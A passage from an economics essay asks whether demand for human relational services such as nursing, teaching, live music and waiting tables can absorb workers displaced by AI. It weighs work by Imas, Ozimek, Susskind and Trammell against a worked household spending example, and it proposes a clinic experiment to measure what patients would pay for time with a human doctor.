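So far the example has assumed that the household wants human involvement for its own sake in everything the £30 buys. Suppose that is true of only £10, and the other £20 goes on services such as tax advice, where the household just wants the right answer. Once machines can give that answer, £90 of its spending is exposed to automation. If those prices halve, it saves £45. Its spending on human services then comes to £37 under the 60% rule and £19 under the 20% rule, which is less than the £30 it started with.

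If the household stops caring at all whether a human provides a service, and machines are cheaper and just as good, it will spend nothing on human services, however rich it becomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's customers, who showed no clear premium for human game designers, may already be in that position for games. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, doubts that people would still prefer a human no matter how good the machine became. The premium people pay today is over today's machines, and a patient who likes human doctors may still choose the machine once it makes far fewer mistakes.

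Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that new machine-made products could have the same effect even if nobody lost their taste for human company. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their extra money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy. Trammell expects AI to invent new products even faster, and each will compete with human services for people's time as well as money.

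Imas replied in the conversation with Patel that performers are the wrong comparison. Machines could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to pharmaceutical companies, but patients may still pay for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. On this view, the relational sector is already large. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields such as education, care and hospitality. That figure probably includes dishwashers and hospital accountants whom customers never meet, which would make it too high as a count of relational jobs.

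### Ozimek's pianists and waiters

In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek looks at jobs that machines could have replaced long ago. He starts with pianists, whom hotels and bars still hire even though the player piano was invented in 1895. Recordings are stronger competition, since they cost almost nothing and feature the best musicians in history, yet bars all over the United States pay bad bands to play. The country has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850.

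A reader replied that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times. There are therefore little more than half as many musicians per person as there were in 1900. Ozimek is right that demand for live music survived a nearly free substitute, but it now supports a smaller share of the workforce.

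His examples from services are less convincing. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, but a tablet can't carry plates. Self-checkout has not replaced the country's 3.2 million cashiers, but it mostly shifts the scanning to customers instead of automating it. The better evidence is that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and may have several people serving each table, which suggests that people buy more attention when they can afford it.

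Ozimek concludes that the human touch appears to be a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, though he says evidence is hard to find. Any income elasticity above zero would make it a normal good. That would be enough to raise spending on human services in the household example, where goods suddenly became cheaper. Once prices stopped falling, human services would need an income elasticity above 1 for their share of spending to keep rising.

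Unlike Imas, Ozimek includes government policy in his forecast. He thinks redistribution would give more people the money to buy human services, and a wage subsidy would raise the pay of the people who provide them. These measures would answer the objection about affordability if governments adopted them. Ozimek calls spreading the income "a political challenge", and several years without such measures could leave many displaced workers unable to buy one another's services.

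### Exclusivity, care and crowded trades

Imas expects demand for relational goods to keep growing because people compare themselves with others. Imas and Madarász's experiments with excluded buyers might suggest that people who want what others lack never have enough. But exclusivity is a poor source of mass employment. If everybody wants to eat at the same forty-seat restaurant, its prices rise, but it still needs staff for only forty seats. Every potter could make one-off pots, but most don't have so many buyers that turning some away makes each pot more desirable.

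Much of the work Imas describes doesn't depend on exclusivity. A dying patient who wants a human nurse loses nothing if every other patient has one. Susskind gives three reasons why people might prefer a human: they see beauty in something a person made, they admire what a person achieved, or they want someone to feel what they are feeling. None of these requires anybody else to go without. Experiments with T-shirts and art prints are therefore weak evidence about demand for nurses and teachers, who account for far more jobs than artists do.

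Everyone can have care and company, but people may eventually have enough of them. A pupil, for example, can attend only so many lessons. But cutting a class from thirty pupils to ten would require three times as many teachers without taking more of the pupils' time, so demand for individual attention could grow a lot before it reached that limit.

Even if demand is strong, human work may not pay well if too many people want it. In the miniature economy, workers earned £59 in total before automation. If they all moved into human services, they would share £41 under the 60% rule, so average pay would fall by 31%. Under the 20% rule they would share £30, and pay would halve. Because automated goods cost half as much as before, workers could still buy a little more than they used to under the 60% rule, but not under the 20% rule.

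Imas told Patel that automation gradually displaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and that they found other work at lower pay. Growth in demand may favour low-skill and high-skill occupations over those in the middle. *Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization* uses a model to estimate that rising incomes explain 64% of the increase in low-skill occupations' share of American employment between 1980 and 2016, and 28% of the increase for high-skill occupations. If the relational sector grows in the same way, it could create many jobs for care assistants and some for surgeons, but few for office workers.

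### The missing numbers

The household example produced anything from £0 to £51 of human services, depending on quantities that researchers have measured badly or not at all.

| Quantity | What it decides in the example | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Extra amount buyers would pay for a human in each job | Whether the household starts with £30 of relational spending or £10 | Results for a few products, such as art prints and games |
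| Income elasticity of relational services | Whether 60% or 20% of the spare money goes to them | An American estimate of 1.20 for services of all kinds |
| Response to cheaper and newer machine-made goods | Whether there is any spare money | Past estimates, which can't cover products that nobody has invented |
| Distribution of the gains from automation | Whether the household has £100 or £50 | Depends on ownership, taxes and politics |
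| What the very rich do with extra income | Whether ten households spend £510 or £316 | Mostly anecdotes |
| Number of people competing for relational jobs | Pay per worker | Few data on which jobs are appearing or disappearing |

Imas admitted this to Patel: "We don't have any data." He wants researchers to estimate what people would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and for the same service with a human doing one of the tasks. For the doctor, that means comparing a diagnosis from a machine alone with the same diagnosis delivered by a person.

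A clinic could run this study with real money. It would give every patient the machine's diagnosis and offer fifteen minutes with a doctor at a randomly chosen price. The share of patients who accepted at £15 or more would show how much of the doctor's time the premium could pay for. Researchers could also estimate the elasticity by giving some patients, chosen at random, a large cash payment beforehand and seeing whether they bought more of the doctor's time than the rest.
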